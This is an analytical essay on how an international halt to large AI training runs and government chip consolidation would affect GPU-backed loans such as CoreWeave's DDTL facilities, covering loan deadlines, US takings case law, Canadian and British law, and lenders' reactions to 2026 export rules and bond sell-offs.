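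There are two good reasons to expect a smaller fall. The first is that demand for running existing models was enormous in 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for a cluster it wanted to use for running finished models, and demand for AI models helped push up H100 rents by 40 percent in about half a year. The draft would leave such uses legal, and Scher and colleagues would also explicitly exempt specialized AI such as self-driving cars. Cheaper computing would presumably attract new customers too. But part of the 2026 demand came from AI companies spending newly raised money, which a ban could make scarce.

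Second, governments might cap the production of new chips. Old chips lose value largely because better ones keep coming out. Suppose the chips behind the example loan are worth $490 million when a cap takes effect, and the cap slows their loss of value from 30 percent a year to 15 percent. A year later they are worth about $417 million, instead of $343 million without the cap. The borrower then owes $357 million, so the lender is fully covered, when it would otherwise have lost $14 million. The draft permits such a cap but doesn't require one.

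Lenders also can't be sure that running models will stay legal. Scher and colleagues focus on training because they hope development will stop before anyone builds a dangerous model. If someone already has, they think governments would have to control the running of models too. An agreement signed late could therefore take away the customers lenders were relying on to replace the training business.

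The training ban is probably a bigger threat than the chip controls to loans that depend on one or two AI developers. It matters much less for DDTL 4.0, because Meta can pay its rent out of advertising revenue. But if the Technical Body ordered a lender's chips switched off because it couldn't monitor them, the chip controls would do far more damage than the training ban.

### Treaty deadlines and loan deadlines

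A loan's deadlines are meant to warn the lenders early, and several are shorter than those in the 2025 agreement, which were set with inspectors in mind.

| What has to happen | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| *2025 draft agreement* | |
| States bring covered clusters into declared facilities | 120 days |
| States give notice before chips move | At least 14 days |
| *DDTL 5.0* | |
| The parent makes up a missed principal payment | 30 days after the payment date |
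| The SPV replaces a suspended customer contract or data center lease | 90 days, or longer if the lenders' agent agrees |
| The SPV uses compensation to repay the loan | 5 business days after receiving it |

Suppose a government suspends work at a cluster on the first day and allows it to restart on day 120, after the facility has passed inspection. The SPV has to replace its suspended customer contract by day 90, but no new customer can use the chips until day 120. If the SPV also received no rent from the first day, its reserve would cover the first monthly payment and part of the second, and the parent would have until about day 90 to make up the difference. The SPV could therefore default a month before the government's day-120 deadline, even though everyone had followed the rules.

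If the cluster kept running until inspectors were ready for it, none of these time limits would begin. The draft would let most large facilities do this, so the 120-day period is less dangerous to lenders than it first appears.

The 14-day notice matters more to a borrower that is still buying chips. CoreWeave signed DDTL 5.0 on May 15, 2026 and had to finish drawing by September 30, which gave it at most 138 days. A transfer rule would add two weeks or more to each delivery, and a 120-day registration process could use up most of the drawing period. CoreWeave might then have to find other money to pay for servers it had already ordered.

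It's also unclear whether the lenders could demand early repayment after a default that a government had caused. DDTL 5.0 allows them to do so after a default "caused by any Credit Party", which means the SPV or one of its subsidiaries. If an official order ended the customer contract, the SPV could argue that the government had caused the default. The lenders would probably reply that the SPV had still failed to pay. This would matter less if the SPV went bankrupt, because the loan would then fall due automatically, whatever the cause.

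If the lenders accelerated the loan in its third year, the borrower would owe an extra charge of 1 percent, or about $5 million in the example. But a borrower whose chips are idle can't pay $516 million at once, or the extra $5 million. The main benefit to the lenders of declaring a default would be the right to take control of the SPV. They might prefer to wait if they expected the chips to be running again soon.

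## If a government takes pledged chips, does the lender get paid?

In the United States, a lender would probably recover a good part of its loan if the government took the chips, but it might get nothing if the government only ordered the owner to switch them off. The difference comes from the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. No court has applied the clause to a halt in AI development, and the nearest cases involve a farm, half-built navy boats, a steel mill and several gold mines.

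### A lien is property

Radford, a Kentucky farmer, had mortgaged his farm to a Louisville bank. In 1934 Congress passed a law that let bankrupt farmers stay on their land for five years at a reasonable rent and then buy it for its appraised value, even if they owed more. Appraisers valued Radford's farm at $4,445. The bank offered $9,205 in cash for it, but the bankruptcy referee accepted the appraisal.

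In *Louisville Bank v. Radford* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down a law that had taken away a bank's rights in a particular farm, including the right to keep its lien until it was repaid in full and the right to have the farm sold. Congress can use its bankruptcy power to cancel a borrower's personal promise to pay, but not to take a lender's existing collateral without compensation.

In *Radford*, the Court suggested that Congress may have more power over property pledged after a law takes effect, so a chip loan signed after a consolidation law might get less protection. The Court later retreated from the decision in 1937, as Levy notes in the encyclopedia entry *Louisville Joint Stock Land Bank v. Radford*. The principle that a lien is property has lasted, but a lender who complained only of delay probably couldn't rely on *Radford*.

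*Armstrong v. United States* (1960) arose after Rice Shipbuilding defaulted on a contract to build 11 boats for the US Navy. The government used a clause in the contract to take ownership of ten unfinished hulls and the leftover materials, on which Rice's unpaid suppliers had liens under Maine law. The liens stayed valid, but nobody can enforce a lien against the federal government's own property. A majority of the Supreme Court held that the government had taken the liens and owed the suppliers whatever the liens had been worth.

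Three justices dissented, but they agreed that the liens were property. They argued that the government had acquired the boats under a contract, without using its power of eminent domain. They thought the lienholders might well have been entitled to payment if the government had formally condemned the boats. An outright seizure of chips would therefore give a lender a stronger case than the one the suppliers won.

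The government would probably have to pay for chips it physically takes, even though they are movable personal property and not land. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a program that made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government. According to Justia's *Just Compensation*, a legal reference page, the Supreme Court called this a physical taking and held that the government must pay for personal property just as it does for land.

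Compensation normally depends on market value. The Supreme Court explained in a 1946 case, reproduced in Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause*, that compensation is based on the owner's loss, regardless of what the government gains. A government that seized chips worth $490 million and left them unused in a warehouse would therefore still owe $490 million.

The lien then moves to the compensation. In *Radford*, the Court described a long-standing practice in which judges sell a bankrupt's property free of liens and transfer the liens to the proceeds. Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code similarly extends a lien on chips to their proceeds, which include claims for their loss. DDTL 5.0 goes further and requires the SPV to use compensation to repay the loan.

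### Has the government taken anything?

In their notes on chip consolidation, Scher and colleagues mention the Takings Clause as one way the United States could carry it out, but the draft agreement gives lenders no right to compensation. Large data centers could stay in private hands, so the government might never seize most of the chips that secure loans.

When the government formally condemns property, it concedes the taking and the parties usually argue only about the price, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court*. If the government denies taking anything, the owner has to sue and prove that it did. An owner whose chips were under a power-off order would almost certainly have to sue.

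Owners can also lose a claim by giving in too early. During the First World War, the owners of a ship at Melbourne had a contract to carry ore. They were warned that the government would take the ship unless they carried wheat instead. They carried the wheat, earned less and sued for the difference. The Supreme Court held that the government had requisitioned neither the ship nor the ore contract, and that the owners' own acts had made the contract impossible to perform. A chip lender might therefore want its borrower to wait for a formal order before shutting down a cluster, even if officials press for quick cooperation.

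### The gold mines

In October 1942, the War Production Board ordered nonessential American gold mines to close, mainly because it hoped their workers and equipment would go to mines producing copper and other metals needed for the war. Owners had 60 days to stop everything except upkeep. The smallest mines were exempt. A month later, the Board barred owners from selling certain machinery without permission and told them to submit itemized lists of it. The 2025 draft similarly provides for chip registers and transfer approvals.

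The mine owners wanted compensation, and the government estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million if they won. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958). The majority pointed out that the government had only wanted the mines to stop consuming scarce resources. The government had never occupied or used the mines and had no need for the gold. The owners' losses were incidental to a lawful regulation, so it owed them nothing.

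A government defending a power-off order could make almost the same argument. It would want to stop a dangerous use of the chips, not to have them for itself, and it would leave them with their owners.

The lender has a good reply, which is that even a temporary ban on using chips can destroy most of their value. The Court relied heavily on the fact that the mining order was temporary and the country was at war. The gold was still in the ground when the order ended in June 1945, but chips that stay off for five years may be nearly worthless when they are turned back on.

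Justice Harlan dissented in the same case because he thought the government should have paid even for a temporary closure. A lender could rely on that dissent, but would be asking a court to go further than the majority did.

### Rules that reduce the value of chips

Restrictions on selling chips are even less likely to lead to compensation. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a federal law that stopped traders from selling artifacts containing parts of eagles and other protected birds, even those they had acquired lawfully before the ban. The Court found no taking, because the owners could still keep, transport or give away the artifacts, or charge people to see them. It called the loss of future profits "a slender reed" for a takings claim when the government hadn't physically restricted the property.

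The draft's transfer rules would probably survive this test. They could make repossessed chips much harder to sell, but a lender could still apply for permission to sell them. A permanent power-off order is different, because the owner of 32,000 GPUs couldn't use them or earn income from holding them, and might not be able to sell or move them either.

One of the two laws in *Andrus* carried out treaties on migratory birds, and the Supreme Court still applied its ordinary takings analysis. So the government probably couldn't avoid paying for seized chips just because it had promised other countries to gather them.

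Courts decide most disputes over whether a regulation has taken property with a three-part test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). A court asks how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and whether the rule resembles an ordinary seizure. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes the test in relation to AI companies' trade secrets.

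Under a ban on large training runs, the chips could still earn money from other work. Even if the ban cut the example borrower's income by 40 percent, a court would probably see an ordinary loss from regulation. An order to power off the chips, however, could remove all the income.

*Expectations.* Lenders could say that they financed lawful equipment for a lawful business. The government could answer that the lenders knew about proposals for a halt by 2026, and that CoreWeave's loan agreement includes treaties among the changes in law it provides for. But knowing about a risk shouldn't automatically defeat the claim, because in 2001 the Supreme Court allowed a landowner to bring a *Penn Central* claim over a rule already in force when the owner acquired the land.

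If the government leaves the chips in private hands, its strongest argument is that consolidation doesn't resemble a seizure. That argument would be weaker if it sealed the racks, took control of the power supply and refused to let anyone move the hardware.

A lender would rather rely on the "total wipeout" rule than the three-part test. Under this rule, which dates from 1992, the Supreme Court requires compensation whenever a regulation removes all economically viable use of land, unless other law already prohibited those uses. Whether the rule covers anything besides land is unclear. Musser describes a tobacco case in which one appeals judge applied it to trade secrets and another thought it should cover only land. In the 1992 opinion, the Court warned that owners of commercial goods should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless.

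The length of a halt would be another point of dispute. In 2002 the Court held that a temporary ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A halt that lasts until scientists know how to build superintelligence safely is temporary in principle, but it might outlast every chip now securing a loan.

The government might also argue that it was responding to an emergency. Courts have long allowed officials to destroy a building to stop a fire without paying its owner, and *Per Se Non-Takings*, a law review article, lists emergencies and national security among the situations where courts refuse compensation outright. If officials thought a cluster was about to produce a dangerous superintelligence, they could compare it to a building in the path of a fire. The comparison is weaker for a cluster that has been running old models for a bank. It's also hard to claim an emergency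 after years of treaty negotiations, when owners then have another 120 days to comply.

*Per Se Non-Takings* also finds that since about 2010 the Supreme Court has moved toward fixed rules that often favor property owners. That could help lenders, but with possibly strange results. One of these rules requires payment for any permanent physical occupation of land, however small. A monitoring device bolted to a data center wall might fall under it, but the compensation would be tiny and go to the building's owner. A power-off order that made the lender's collateral worthless wouldn't fall under that rule if nothing was installed.

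Under current case law, the government would have the advantage over a lender if it ordered chips switched off for a limited time. The outcome is much harder to predict if the order is permanent and the chips can't be sold. The lender could cite *Armstrong*, where the Court found that destroying all the value of a lien had every element of a taking, although in that case the government had ended up owning the boats subject to the lien.

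### The customer contract may not count

Chip lenders rely mainly on customer contracts for repayment, and the Takings Clause protects those contracts poorly.

In 1917 a company called Omnia held a contract to buy steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company for less than the market price. Before Allegheny had delivered any, the government requisitioned all the plate Allegheny would produce in 1918 and told the steelmaker to ignore the contract. Omnia claimed to have lost $990,000. In *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court agreed that the contract was property but held that the government had taken only the steel. The contract was "not appropriated but ended," so the government owed Omnia nothing for it. The Court worried that otherwise the government would have to pay for an "appalling number" of contracts every time it mobilized for war.

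A neocloud is in a better position than Omnia because it owns the chips the government would take. It resembles Allegheny, which had a right to fair compensation for its steel. But the Supreme Court added that Allegheny couldn't insist on its contract price. A neocloud would presumably get the market value of its chips and lose the rent its customer had promised.

In the example loan, the contract has three years left after the second payment and should bring in $280 million a year after operating costs. At an 8 percent discount rate, that income is worth about $722 million today. The chips alone might be worth $360 million to $490 million. An award based on the chips' value would leave the lender short of the $516 million it is owed, as in the earlier calculations. An award based on the contract income would repay the lender in full, with about $206 million left over.

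Lenders could argue that the contract is part of the chips' value. In an older case, the government took a lock and dam from a company that had the right to charge boats a toll. The Supreme Court made the government pay for the toll right as well as the structure, because together they were in effect a going concern. A cluster that is installed, connected to power and rented out for years also looks like a going concern, and a buyer would pay more for it than for the servers alone.

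The government would answer that the toll right came from a state and was an integral part of the dam, whereas a rental contract is a private agreement involving chips. In *Omnia* the Court also noted that federal and state authorities had invited the company to build the dam. No government made a similar promise to the lenders behind CoreWeave's loans.

A better precedent for lenders is *Brooks-Scanlon v. United States* (1924). The government took an unfinished ship, used the payments and plans the buyer had already provided, and had the builder complete it. The Supreme Court held that the government had put itself in the buyer's shoes and so had taken the buyer's rights under the contract. If a government took over an SPV, kept the chips running and collected rent from the same customer, the lender could argue that it had taken the SPV's place in the same way. But a shutdown would end the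 rental business, so the case would look more like *Omnia*.

The rule in *Omnia* costs lenders most when the contract pays more than the chips could earn elsewhere, especially if the lenders relied on a strong customer's contract to support a loan that the hardware couldn't support by itself. If market rents have risen well above the contract rent, as some did in 2026, the chips alone may be worth more than the debt.

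The lender's loss also depends on the date at which the government values the chips. Suppose a training ban takes effect in January and cuts the market value of the example chips from $490 million to $294 million, and the government buys them in June. When the government takes property for a project, US courts generally try to ignore any fall in price caused by that project. The lender would therefore argue that the ban was part of the same project and that the government owes $490 million. The government would argue that the ban was a separate regulation and offer $294 million. If the government won, the lender's loss would rise from $26 million to $222 million.

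If a requisition ends the customer's contract, the customer normally stops paying. A hell-or-high-water lease might be an exception, because the tenant has promised to keep paying no matter what happens to the chips. The lender could then collect from the tenant as well as claim against the government, though it couldn't keep more than it was owed. Whether it could collect from the tenant would depend on how the lease treats a government seizure and whether the tenant still had the money.

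### Dividing an award that is too small

When the government pays for the chips, the money goes first to lenders with a lien on them, in order of priority. In the boat case, the government had the senior lien, for about $141,000 it had advanced to Rice, the shipbuilder. The Supreme Court held that the suppliers had a right to whatever the boats and materials would have sold for above that amount. If they could have sold for the roughly $198,000 Rice had spent on them, about $57,000 would have been left for the suppliers.

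The table adds to the example loan a creditor with an $80 million second lien on the chips and a group of unsecured creditors owed $200 million.

| Award for the chips ($m) | Chip lender, owed 516 ($m) | Second lienholder, owed 80 ($m) | Left for unsecured creditors, owed 200 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| 490 | 490 | 0 | 0 |
| 550 | 516 | 34 | 0 |
| 667 | 516 | 80 | 71 |

Unsecured creditors get nothing from the award unless it exceeds the two secured debts combined. They may also have to share the borrower's other assets with the chip lender. If the award is $360 million, the chip lender is still owed $156 million, which it can claim as an unsecured creditor. Adding the second secured lender's $80 million and the original unsecured creditors' $200 million brings total claims to $436 million. If the borrower had another $50 million in unpledged cash, each creditor would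 get about 11 cents on the dollar. The chip lender would receive another $18 million, and the original unsecured creditors would receive $23 million.

In practice an SPV has few unsecured creditors, and its lenders have a lien on nearly all its cash. The unsecured creditors with the most at stake are those who lent to the parent, such as the investors who bought CoreWeave's notes in April 2026. They would benefit from an award to an SPV only if money was left after the SPV repaid its own lenders. If the award did not cover a loan that CoreWeave had guaranteed, the SPV's lenders could pursue CoreWeave for the shortfall and compete with the noteholders for its remaining assets.

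A chip maker's residual value guarantee might cover part of the gap if it treats a forced sale to the government like any other sale. A chip maker facing claims on many guarantees at once would have a strong reason to argue that its guarantees don't.

### Waiting for the money

The gold mines closed under a government order in 1942. One owner sued in 1950 and lost. In 1952 the Court of Claims let a similar case go ahead, without yet deciding whether the government had to pay, and Congress extended the deadline so that other owners could sue. That court ruled for six of the companies in 1956, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1958, 16 years after the order.

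The closure order didn't cancel or postpone the mine owners' debts. In 1943 the Senate passed a bill to give them some relief from creditors, but it died in a House committee. An order to power off chips wouldn't automatically cancel or postpone their owners' debts either.

Even a lender who wins in court can lose a lot by waiting. US courts normally add interest from the date of the taking, but the rate needn't match the loan's. Suppose the government takes the example chips, and five years later a court awards $490 million plus 4 percent annual interest, or about $596 million in total. If the loan's rate is 8 percent, the debt would have grown to about $758 million by then, and the lender's shortfall from $26 million to $162 million. Legal fees would add to the shortfall.

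Under the *Timbers* decision, a lender still waiting for its money would generally stop earning interest if the borrower went bankrupt.

Formal condemnation should be faster, because the government has already conceded that it must pay something. A lender that couldn't afford to wait might accept a low offer from the government, or sell its claim at a discount to an investor who could.

### Canada and Britain

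CoreWeave's lenders also have security over its Canadian subsidiaries. Canada's constitution doesn't guarantee compensation for taken property, so Parliament could pass a consolidation law that explicitly rules it out. Without such a clause, Canadian courts would generally presume that the government must pay for what it takes. In *Annapolis Group v. Halifax* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a regulation can count as a taking if it removes all reasonable uses of a property and gives the government some advantage from it. A power-off order might remove all reasonable uses of the chips without giving the government an advantage, because it would get no computing from them.

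English courts have treated requisitioned contracts much as the US Supreme Court did. *Omnia* cites a 1915 English case in which the government requisitioned wheat that its owners had sold but not yet delivered. The sellers didn't have to compensate the buyer, because the requisition had made delivery impossible. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, to which Britain is a party, a government normally has to compensate people when it deprives them of their property, but often doesn't when it only controls how they use it. A lender in Britain would therefore have the same trouble with a power-off order as one in the United States.

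## What happened to chip-backed lending under the shocks of 2026?

Two shocks in late 2026 give some idea of how lenders might react to a halt, though both were much milder than a power-off order. In October, investors lost confidence in CoreWeave, and its unsecured notes fell below 80 cents on the dollar, but the loans secured on its chips and customer contracts stayed close to full value. In November, a new US rule restricted who could buy and use advanced chips. Banks froze work on one loan within about two days and delayed several others.

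### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. On November 15, 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) released a rule meant to close this gap, and it took effect four days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary in which "BIS" is the bureau and not the central banks' organization, describes several parts that matter to lenders:

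- Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries, needs a US license. Transactions with qualifying US-headquartered companies are exempt.
- Anywhere in the world, a seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that supplies Chinese companies with computing power above a certain limit.
- Data centers that were already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

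The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure the US government uses for export controls. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, which would cost about $24 million at 2025 prices. The 2025 draft agreement would cover much smaller clusters, but a neocloud with 32,000 H100s could exceed the US limit by renting less than 3 percent of them to Chinese customers.

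The rule also makes some collateral harder to sell. If a lender repossessed chips in Malaysia, it would probably need a US license to sell them to most local buyers. Suppose the license took three months and the chips in the example loan were worth $490 million at the start. If chips lost 30 percent of their value a year, the wait would cost the lender about $42 million. The lender could avoid the wait by selling to an American company, but it would have fewer bidders.

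### Banks stopped work on new loans

Aolani Cloud, a neocloud in Singapore, had recently begun inviting banks to join a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was going to use in a Malaysian data center. By November 18, the day before the rule took effect, bankers had frozen work on the loan, according to The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026). Bankers at five lenders had discussed pulling out or not joining because they feared breaking the rule. DBS, the Singapore bank arranging the loan, declined to comment. Aolani said it was working with regulators and lenders so that the project could go ahead legally.

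The banks could act this fast because they were still deciding whether to join the loan and needed no contractual grounds to stay out.

By November 25, Bloomberg had identified four loans, worth $7.8 billion together, that faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, relayed these findings and noted that nobody had reported a cancellation. The first four loans in the table total about $7.8 billion. The other two come from AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters story.

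| Borrower | Loan | Chinese connection | What lenders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | Up to $6.6 billion | Clients include ByteDance | Some delayed; two US banks added a default clause |
| Aolani | $480 million | ByteDance | Froze work on the loan |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Clients include Alibaba | One bank decided not to join |
| Thai data center | $300 million | — | A private credit fund withdrew |
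| PaleBlueDot | About $600 million | Site meant for Xiaohongshu, a social media company | Asked whether the borrower needs a license |
| Zankore | Up to $3.1 billion | — | Asked about licenses; stopped bringing in more lenders |

Some of these loans aren't chip-backed, because they pay for buildings. Most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg or Reuters.

Bridge's loan is the only one where the reports describe a specific contract term. Citigroup and JPMorgan added wording that makes Bridge responsible for following US export controls, including the Entity List, which places special trade restrictions on certain foreign organizations. A breach could let the banks declare a default. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that this wording is more specific than the usual sanctions terms, though the banks could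 still change it.

If the borrower in the example rented chips to a Chinese company without a required license, its lenders might be able to demand the whole $516 million at once, even if it had made every payment.

The two banks apparently wanted the clause before the rule came out. According to Dina, the change came before news broke of a relationship between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the founder of Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud that the United States suspects of smuggling Nvidia chips into China. That news came before the rule. The banks also had their own reason to be careful. Campbell's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks* reports that they lent in 2025 to a data center operator that did business with Megaspeed. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders told Bloomberg that their firms hadn't changed their loan terms.

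### Banks that had already promised the money

Digital Halo's loan was fully underwritten, so one or more banks had promised to provide all $372 million even if no other lender joined. Underwriters normally plan to sell most of a loan like this, but if other banks stay away, they have to keep more of it than they wanted.

Suppose a bank underwrote the whole $800 million example loan, planning to keep $200 million. If a new rule scared off the other lenders, the bank would have four times the exposure it planned.

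Banks also had trouble reducing the risk of loans they had already made. DBS was working on a deal to transfer the risk on about $1 billion of loans to investors, but CFi.CN reported on November 26 that the news had slowed the deal. Citigroup, Standard Chartered and the big Singapore banks began reviewing their data center clients.

Nobody knows how long this caution will last. Loan bankers in Singapore thought GPU financing in Southeast Asia could slow for six to twelve months. The rating agency S&P wrote on November 24 that lenders would probably stay cautious even if the government withdrew the rule the next day, because they had seen how far US policy could reach.

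But banks haven't abandoned the region. Borrowers in Asia and the Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centers from January to December 2, 2026, 45 percent more than in 2025. The rule had been in force for only two weeks by then, so the total mostly reflects earlier lending. According to the French bank Natixis, projects with Chinese owners and tenants account for only $3.6 billion of the $48 billion in joint bank loans to Southeast Asian data centers since 2023. Many borrowers can therefore replace or avoid Chinese customers. They would have fewer alternatives under a worldwide limit on training, because it would affect customers everywhere.

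### DayOne and its blacklisted tenant

On November 23 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and several of its subsidiaries on the Entity List. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. One of the subsidiaries, Speedmatrix, rented 18 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia from DayOne, a data center operator. On November 24 DayOne began contacting its lenders about Speedmatrix, and it told them it would end the relationship within 90 days, according to Faisal (2026), in *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens*. Bloomberg first reported the story, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify it, according to Coglianese (2026), in *DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports*.

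The reports don't identify the clause DayOne is using to end the contracts or mention any demand from its lenders. DayOne did have reasons to keep its lenders and investors happy. It had been planning to sell shares to the public, and Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reported that it had put those plans on hold.

A landlord's decision like this can hurt a chip lender as much as an official order to move. Eighteen megawatts would power about 150 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, or almost 11,000 chips, before allowing for cooling. If Speedmatrix had financed a cluster of that size with a loan like CoreWeave's DDTL 5.0, the early end of its data center lease would be a default. It would have 90 days to find a landlord willing to take a blacklisted tenant. Bridge had replaced Megaspeed with another customer earlier in the year. Nobody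 has reported what chips Speedmatrix keeps at the site or whether a lender has a lien on them.

A lender in this position could repossess the chips, but selling them to a buyer in Malaysia would fall under the license rule. The lender would also have a weak claim for compensation, because the government wouldn't have taken the chips or ordered anyone to switch them off.

### A signed loan that nobody has drawn

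Zankore is a neocloud in Indonesia that the telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison is developing with Nokia and Nvidia. In September 2026 it signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion for chips and other computing equipment. By early December it hadn't drawn any of the money, and the effort to bring in more lenders had stalled. AsiaOne reports that lenders including Citigroup, ING, Natixis and United Overseas Bank were asking whether Zankore could legally import the chips and rent them out remotely, and what would happen if the US government delayed, refused or withdrew a license.

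Lenders usually have more power before a borrower draws the money than afterwards. Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told Reuters that lenders might make a US license one of the conditions for drawing the loan. Two other people told Reuters that lenders may prefer to cancel a signed but undrawn loan if a neocloud can't get a license.

Cancelling costs the lender little, though it might lose some fees, but it could be disastrous for the borrower. Suppose the neocloud in the example has ordered $1,000 million of chips and has only $200 million of its own. If the lenders cancel the $800 million loan before the first draw, the neocloud has to find $800 million elsewhere or break its contract with the supplier. It may also have to keep paying for a building and electricity that it can't use.

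Nvidia's involvement with Zankore evidently didn't settle the lenders' doubts. But a partner in a project doesn't necessarily guarantee the project's debt, and Reuters doesn't mention an Nvidia guarantee for this loan.

The guarantees Nvidia has offered other borrowers protect lenders against only some effects of a chip rule. If a neocloud lost its Chinese customers, Nvidia could rent the spare capacity and the loan payments could continue. But if the chips never received a license to enter the country, there would be no capacity to rent, and a resale guarantee wouldn't help much because the borrower would have no chips to sell.

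Lenders also can't count on a chip maker's support until it has signed a contract. The Datatech Times' *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals over antitrust fears* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Nvidia stopped making revenue-sharing deals to finance AI cloud companies, less than two months after introducing them. A neocloud planning a loan around such a deal could have lost the deal for reasons unrelated to its own business.

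### CoreWeave's notes and its loans

CoreWeave's troubles in October began with a worldwide sell-off in AI shares and bonds rather than with government action. The sell-off started on October 7, amid worries about how much companies were spending on data centers. On October 14 CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5 percent and the unsecured notes it had issued in April traded at 81 cents on the dollar, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). CoreWeave responded that its customer contracts would more than cover its debts.

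CoreWeave's notes recovered to 83 cents on October 19, after Goldman Sachs recommended the company's shares. The next day, shares in Elice Group, a South Korean neocloud, lost more than 32 percent in their stock market debut, and CoreWeave's notes fell to new lows. *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (Burns, 2026) also gives prices for the chip-backed loans.

| Debt | Lien on chips and contracts? | Price per dollar owed, October 20–22 |
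|---|---|---|
| $2.75 billion notes at 9.75% | No | 79.25 cents at the lowest |
| $1.25 billion notes at 9.625% | No | 77.5 cents at the lowest |
| DDTL 4.0, $8.5 billion | Yes | 98.5 to 99.5 cents |
| DDTL 5.0, $3.1 billion | Yes | 99 to 99.5 cents |
| DDTL 5.5, $2.6 billion | Yes | 97.75 to 98.75 cents |

At 79.25 cents on the dollar, the April notes were worth about $570 million less than CoreWeave owed on them. A buyer at that price would earn almost 16 percent a year if CoreWeave paid in full, so investors must have thought it might not.

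The price of default insurance gives a rough estimate of the risk. Five years of protection on CoreWeave's debt cost about 5.47 percent of the insured amount per year at the end of June and 8.81 percent on October 12. Suppose a default would cost the insurer 60 percent of the debt, which is a common assumption. The yearly default risk that would make 8.81 percent a fair price is

8.81% ÷ 0.60 ≈ 14.7%.

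That gives a probability of default over five years of 1 − e^(−0.147 × 5), or about 52 percent. The same calculation gives 37 percent for the end of June. These figures are probably too high, because insurers charge extra for taking the risk.

### What the gap means

Some of the gap between the notes and the loans comes from how they are repaid and has little to do with the collateral. CoreWeave has to repay each issue of notes in one lump sum, but it repays the loans in instalments, so lenders get much of their money back sooner. If investors wanted 14 percent a year instead of 8 percent on a five-year debt, a bond with all its principal due at the end would fall to about 79 cents on the dollar, close to the price of CoreWeave's April notes. The example loan, with its five equal payments, would fall only to 86 cents.

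Interest rates explain some of the remaining 12 or 13 cents. The notes pay a fixed rate, so they lost value when interest rates rose in 2026, while most of the loans pay a floating rate. Most of the rest is probably due to the lenders' claims on the chips and contracts.

Investors don't seem to have relied much on CoreWeave's guarantee. CoreWeave guarantees DDTL 5.0 but not DDTL 4.0, and both traded at about 99 cents on the dollar. The comparison isn't perfect, because DDTL 4.0 has Meta as its customer. DDTL 5.5 did slightly worse than the others, losing about three cents since the beginning of October even though it pays 5.5 percentage points over SOFR, probably because its customer contracts end well before the debt does.

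Chip-backed loans might not hold up as well under a consolidation rule. In October, investors worried about whether CoreWeave had borrowed too much and whether it could borrow more. George Schultze, who runs an investment firm specializing in troubled companies, called the company "'Exhibit One' for overleveraged balance sheets." A lien helps with that kind of problem because the chips can keep earning money for the lenders even if the parent company fails. If a government switched off the chips or ended the contracts, the lenders would lose that protection.

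Secured lenders could even do worse than unsecured ones. Suppose the example loan is non-recourse, like DDTL 4.0, and a permanent power-off order makes the chips worthless. The lender is owed $516 million and gets nothing, because it has no claim on the parent. If the parent owes its unsecured noteholders $200 million and can sell its data center sites for $80 million, the noteholders get 40 cents on the dollar.

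### Has anyone priced a halt?

Burns and MarketWatch quote investors and analysts who worry about debt, interest rates, data-center spending and the difficulty of raising more money. Burns also mentions worries about power supply. Nobody they quote mentions a treaty or a government-ordered halt to AI. Two articles about a sell-off are weak evidence of views across the market, and a company's risk disclosures or a rating agency's full report could still discuss a halt. S&P's November note is about policy risk, but it concerns export controls.

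The mention of treaties in CoreWeave's DDTL 5.0 agreement is standard wording in US loan agreements, so it isn't a sign that the lenders were thinking about an AI treaty.

The loan prices imply a rough upper limit on the probability investors gave to a halt. The floating-rate part of DDTL 4.0 pays 2.25 percentage points a year over SOFR, and a buyer at 99 cents on the dollar would earn roughly another 0.3 points a year from the discount. If a halt would wipe out the loan, that margin of about 2.5 points would compensate for a 2.5 percent annual chance of a halt, leaving nothing for other risks. Investors who expected to recover half their money could accept an annual chance of about 5 percent.

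Investors' own figure must have been lower, because they also wanted to be paid for the risk of ordinary defaults. For many of them it may have been zero. It's impossible to tell from a price whether an investor thinks a halt is very unlikely or has never thought about it.

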